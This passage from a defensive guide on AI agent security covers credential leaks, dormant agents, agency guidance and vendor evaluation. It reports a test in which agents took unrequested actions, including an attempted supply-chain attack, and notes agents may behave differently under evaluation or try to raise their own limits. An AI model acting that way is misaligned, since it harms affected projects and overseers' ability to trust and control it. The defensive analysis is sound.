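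Eight days later, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but someone could have used the same token to distribute malware.

| Incident | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
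| Cloudflare | First login with the stolen credential to the main theft | 4.5 days |
| Cloudflare | Main theft to Salesloft revoking the connection | 3 days |
| Cloudflare | Main theft to Cloudflare learning of it | 6 days |
| Cline | Private report to first action | 39 days |
| Cline | Publication of the flaw to removal of the AI workflow | Under 30 minutes |
| Cline | Unauthorised release to revocation of the token | About 8 hours |

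These are only two cases, from companies that chose to publish unusually detailed accounts, but in both, the longest delays came before anyone began to respond. Faster token revocation would not have helped Cloudflare during the days before it knew about the thief. Cline acted quickly once it started, but needed a better check that it had revoked the right token. It now tests the credential itself and has replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system in which GitHub vouches for each release.

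### Agents that nobody uses

A forgotten agent can leave the same kind of opening as Cline's forgotten token. In October 2026, Arrakis Security (the security company, not the microVM product) published a 12-week study of thousands of agents in its customers' live systems. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180 days. The idle agents kept their credentials and connections.

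About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19% of all the enabled agents in the study, could still be started from outside the company through a web address that didn't verify who was calling. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent. Across all the agents, 19% had keys or tokens that never expired in their settings.

Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), a copy of Arrakis's press release, has a broader headline than the study supports. The sample consists of Arrakis's own customers, who may differ from other companies, and Arrakis benefits if readers worry about forgotten agents. Some agents also run only once a quarter, so 60 days without activity doesn't prove that nobody needs them. The 180-day figure of 44% is better evidence, because a quarterly agent should have run at least once in that time, and it still leaves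 a lot of idle agents with standing access.

Pogorelec quotes Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, who blames the lack of an owner at most companies. Agents that run on employees' logins, like many of those Markovic describes, are especially easy to forget.

### Retiring an agent

Only 9% of the respondents in Postman's survey had a process for retiring agents, but a small company can write one in an afternoon. The invented shop's opening-hours agent, for example, could go through these steps:

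1. Name an owner when creating the agent. The support manager is responsible for this one. If she leaves, her replacement takes it over, and if nobody does, the agent pauses.
2. Give the agent and its credentials an expiry date, such as 90 days away. To renew, the owner confirms that the shop still needs the agent and checks what it can reach. An agent that runs once a quarter needs a longer period, or it could expire just before its next job.
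3. When the agent expires, turn off its schedule and every address that can start it, but keep its settings for 30 days. Anyone who still depends on it will probably complain during that time.
4. Revoke its credentials at each service, including any OAuth connections that an employee approved for it. Stop paying for services that only this agent used.
5. Test that the old credentials fail.
6. Delete the agent, its stored files and the remaining copies of its keys. Keep the logs for as long as the shop might need to investigate a past action.

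In the fifth step, the tester should use the credential from the agent's settings, because the one on the provider's management page may be different, as it was at Cline. A harmless request is enough, such as asking for the account name. The tester should send it from a computer that can normally reach the service and confirm that the service rejected the credential, because a network error wouldn't show that the credential had stopped working.

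The tester should also wait, because a Google API key that fails one minute after deletion may work again on the next request. The deletion reaches some of Google's servers later than others. The shop could test once immediately, to catch a mistake like Cline's, and several times after the longest known delay. If any of the later requests succeeds, somebody has probably revoked the wrong credential.

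## Judging whether a platform is secure enough

The invented shop can test its own keys, but it can't inspect the platform's servers or see how the developer trained the model. To judge a platform, the shop needs a standard to compare the platform with and evidence it can check for itself. Government agencies supplied much of that standard in 2026.

### What the agencies ask for

ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on May 1, 2026. The NSA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, says the guidance covers privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability risks.

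The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also a co-author, followed with its own interim advice on August 20 and is working on formal guidance to replace it. Turner summarizes the interim advice in detail in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

| | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Give each agent the minimum access for its task, check every request centrally and never let an agent change its own privileges | Decide how much autonomy the job needs, run the agent in a sandbox and block network connections by default |
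| Credentials | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is done | Give each agent a unique identity and the shortest workable credentials, and use a proxy to add them to requests out of the agent's sight |
| Oversight | Have a person approve high-impact actions, and let the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are | Name the people responsible, monitor higher-risk agents in real time and be able to halt any agent at once |

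Most of these demands match controls described earlier, but a few go further. The six agencies want companies to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent not on it. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. The NCSC suggests running new agents only during office hours at first, when staff can watch them. It also warns that software may shorten the earlier text of a long task and drop an important limit, so operators may need to repeat that limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should run the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible.

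One scenario in the joint guidance resembles the invented shop. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions because the system still relies on those old checks, and can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions for each request would have stopped much of this.

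US agencies issued further advice in October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes guidance that urges developers of the most advanced models to strengthen the sandboxes in which they test them. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary.

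### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The strictest recommendation in the joint guidance is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do the job or whether the organisation could drop the task.

Deployment has already gone beyond this advice. Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the same guidance. Most respondents in Illumio's survey let AI take actions that used to need human approval. Cunningham (2026), who works for the security vendor Darktrace, notes that organisations are putting agents into production before the standards and controls are settled.

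The agencies have good reasons for caution. Prompt injection has no complete fix, and the agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents also sometimes take drastic actions that nobody requested. CIR Magazine reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 instances, across ten test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack on an open-source project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. Test runs like these show what agents can do, but they don't measure how often a support agent would do it.

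The main weakness of the advice is that the agencies set no threshold for "low-risk". Read strictly, it would rule out the hypothetical support agent, because customers' addresses are sensitive, and most other useful support agents too. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the guidance, which recommends extra approvals for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones. A company that followed the low-risk rule would seldom need either. A ban can also backfire if employees start using agents without the company's knowledge.

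The NCSC's interim advice is easier to apply. Under it, organisations decide how much risk they can accept and add controls until the agent fits within that limit. The difference may be partly due to the intended readers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists large organisations, infrastructure and government as the audience for the joint guidance, while ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says the NCSC's advice is also meant for small and medium-sized organisations.

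A company can combine the two approaches by judging a task's risk after applying hard limits. It should assume that the model will do whatever an attacker wants, and ask whether the business could survive the result. At launch, the hypothetical support agent was clearly too risky. With the limits described earlier, an attacker could take at most $5,000 a day and see only the records of customers with open tickets, which many shops could survive. An agent that can delete the only backup, or read every patient's file at a hospital, would still be too risky, because nobody can undo the damage.

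### Who answers for what

An agent usually depends on at least four parties. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes agent security as a shared responsibility. The forum represents developers of advanced AI, who have an interest in sharing both the work and the blame. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the duties in more detail in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

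The table applies both documents to the invented shop. It assumes that the platform's owner builds and hosts the agent software. If the shop wrote its own agent, some of the platform's duties would fall to the shop.

| Party | Who it is here | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Defend the model against prompt injection, test it before release and announce important changes |
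| Platform | The company that hosts the agent | Provide permission checks, isolation, logs and a stop control that the agent can't override |
| Deployer | The shop | Set the limits, manage credentials, choose which actions need a person and watch the logs |
| Service provider | The payment service | Neither document gives it a firm duty, though the forum says such services may be able to detect an agent's authority |

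The empty space in the last row can lose the shop money. Suppose the support manager notices false refunds and presses the platform's stop button. The platform halts the agent within a second, as it should, but 12 refunds of $50 are already waiting at the payment service. Nobody cancels them because the shop assumed the stop button covered everything. The requests are valid, so the payment service processes them, and the shop loses $600.

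Bengio and colleagues say that whoever controls the agent's environment, which could be the deployer, the platform or both, should reverse the agent's effects when necessary. Here, neither can recall a payment without the payment service. That dependence would be more serious if the agent had changed suppliers' bank details.

Other duties have no clear owner either. Bengio and colleagues say monitoring must run independently of the agent, but the developer, the platform or someone else may provide it. They leave how to retire agents to future work. The Frontier Model Forum lists tool makers among the responsible parties but gives them no specific task, although a bad tool can both run harmful code and pass hostile text to the model.

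The shop can close many of these gaps by listing who is responsible for each duty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC wants organisations to settle before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The shop should add who can reverse what the agent has done. Each duty needs one named person, and if that person works for another company, the duty should be in the contract. A small shop may be unable to negotiate a contract with a large platform, in which case it should treat every duty the platform hasn't accepted as its own.

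### Ten questions for a platform

Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action by an agent should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements from end to end. A platform's sales material is therefore weak evidence, and a customer should ask for demonstrations where possible.

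| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can you trace one action? | Pick a refund from last month and follow it back to the agent, the customer and the ticket | The trail ends at a shared account or an employee's name |
| 2. How narrow can access be? | Give the agent a token for one customer and have it request another customer's record | The request succeeds, or the narrowest option is "read all" |
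| 3. Can the agent read its credentials? | Store a fake key in the usual way, then search the agent's files, environment variables and conversation for it | The key appears in any of them |
| 4. Does revocation work? | "Revoke this agent's token and show me the next call fail" | A later call succeeds, or the vendor shows only a page that says "revoked" |
| 5. What do agents share? | A written description of the runtime, and a test in which one agent looks for another's file | The agent finds the file, or nobody can say what is shared |
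| 6. Where can the agent's code connect? | Have the code contact an unlisted site and look up an unlisted domain name | Either attempt gets through |
| 7. Can an agent loosen its own limits? | Have the agent try to raise its spending limit or turn off an approval | The change takes effect without a person |
| 8. What does "stop" cover? | Stop an agent that has sub-agents running and actions waiting | A sub-agent continues, or a waiting action goes through without warning |
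| 9. How well does it resist prompt injection? | Full test results, with the method, date and model version | One percentage with no explanation |
| 10. How do you handle security flaws? | A contact for reports, past notices and the history of one serious flaw | No contact, or notices that don't tell customers what to do |

The shop can answer questions 1 to 4 and 6 to 8 without a vendor's engineer by testing in a trial account with made-up customers. For question 4, it should keep repeating the call until the longest delay the vendor acknowledges has passed, because some deleted keys fail once and then work again.

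A failure shouldn't rule a platform out if the shop can compensate for it. If the platform can't restrict network connections, the shop may be able to send them through its own proxy. If revocation is slow, short-lived tokens can make up for much of the delay. But the shop shouldn't connect real data to a platform that offers only "read all" access to customer records or lets an agent raise its own limits, unless the database or the payment service enforces a narrower rule.

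The questions should also cover how customers can challenge the agent's decisions. If the agent refuses a refund and the customer disputes it, the support manager needs to see which rule caused the refusal and be able to overturn the decision. A log that helps only security investigators doesn't meet Surapani and colleagues' third condition.

### How to read test results

As with the permission systems described earlier, a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent refuses too much. A vendor should therefore report it alongside the share of legitimate requests that the agent wrongly refuses, the work it creates for people and the delay it adds. Here are invented results for two platforms that the shop is comparing:

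| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 1% | 4% |
| Legitimate tickets wrongly refused | 15% | 2% |
| Tickets that needed a person's approval | 5% | 10% |
| Extra delay for each ticket | 1 second | 4 seconds |

Platform A could truthfully advertise that it blocks 99% of attacks, but out of 400 legitimate tickets a day, it would wrongly refuse 60 and send 20 for approval. At five minutes per refusal and one minute per approval, staff would spend 5 hours and 20 minutes a day on them. Platform B would wrongly refuse 8 and send 40 for approval, which would take 1 hour and 20 minutes. Platform B's longer delay would hardly matter for email, though it would be awkward on the phone.

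Platform A's 1% also understates the risk, because an attacker can open more than one ticket. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For Platform B, it would be about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent. An attack that fails once may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do much better than this calculation suggests.

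The shop should therefore expect some attacks to succeed on either platform. If a successful attack exposes only one customer's orders, Platform B is probably the better choice because it saves staff about four hours a day, but neither platform is secure enough if an attack exposes the whole database.

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, so they provide little evidence of how a platform would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Bengio and colleagues cite work by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which found that defences can withstand known attacks and still fail against new ones. Vendors can also tune a defence to a public test. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a platform is secure, though a high rate is strong evidence that it is weak. Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether an update has made a platform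 worse.

A better test gives skilled people a description of the defence and lets them revise their attacks after each failure. The report should state how many attempts they made, how long they had and who paid them. It should also name the model version, since a result for one model may not hold for its replacement. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that small changes in wording can alter results and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many agent security problems have no standard benchmark, so two vendors' percentages usually can't be compared directly.

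The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as a model that tries to recognise malicious text, from deterministic ones, such as a fixed rule on which sites an agent can reach. A success rate makes sense for a probabilistic control. But if even one forbidden call gets past a fixed rule, the rule or its code is wrong, and the vendor should fix it rather than report a 99.9% success rate.

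Human approval also needs testing, because people may click through prompts out of habit. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. A vendor that relies on approvals should report how many prompts a typical task produces and how many harmful requests reviewers caught. The shop could run its own test by adding ten fake refund requests to a week's approvals, with the payment service set to block them, and counting how many the support manager rejects.

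### What OWASP's lists and a vendor's record add

OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications gives customers and vendors common names for the main dangers, which makes it a good check on a threat model. The shop's five questions about its agents, for example, might have missed cascading failures, in which one fault spreads from agent to agent. Bengio and colleagues list some of OWASP's remedies, such as capping in advance how much damage one fault can do and checking every sensitive tool call against a written rule. In a separate guide, OWASP recommends limiting how often an agent can call its tools and watching for attempts to get around its permissions.

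A vendor's claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10" proves little by itself, because the vendor may have tested a defence against each risk or only written a paragraph about it. A top-ten list also omits lower-ranked risks. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that OWASP's older list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents, so the shop should ask which list a vendor means.

OWASP has also introduced a maturity framework for agent security, which describes stages of progress so that a company can see what to improve next. The NCSC's interim advice gives a simple example with four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, an agent can connect anywhere, and at the highest, it has no outside access and uses a model that runs locally. The highest level isn't always the right goal. The hypothetical support agent has to reach the payment service, so the shop should aim for a short list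 of permitted connections. A high rating describes a company's general practices, so one badly configured agent can still leak data.

The number of published flaws is a poor way to compare vendors unless they are similar in age, size and openness to researchers. OpenClaw had over 100 published flaws by mid-2026, which could reflect careless programming, intense scrutiny of a very popular product, or both. A platform with none may be secure, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it.

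The speed of a fix is more informative, but it also needs context. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days, while Google took about seven months to finish fixing Rogue Agent, which was probably a much harder job. Even so, seven months is a long time for customers to be exposed without knowing it. Cline's failure to act on a private report for 39 days is a worse sign than either, because it suggests that nobody was handling such reports.

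A quick fix can also be incomplete, as it was for AgentCore. The shop should ask whether the vendor removed the cause or only blocked the researcher's example, and whether anyone outside the vendor tested the fix. In a good notice, the vendor also states which versions are affected, whether an attack could appear in the logs, and what customers should check.
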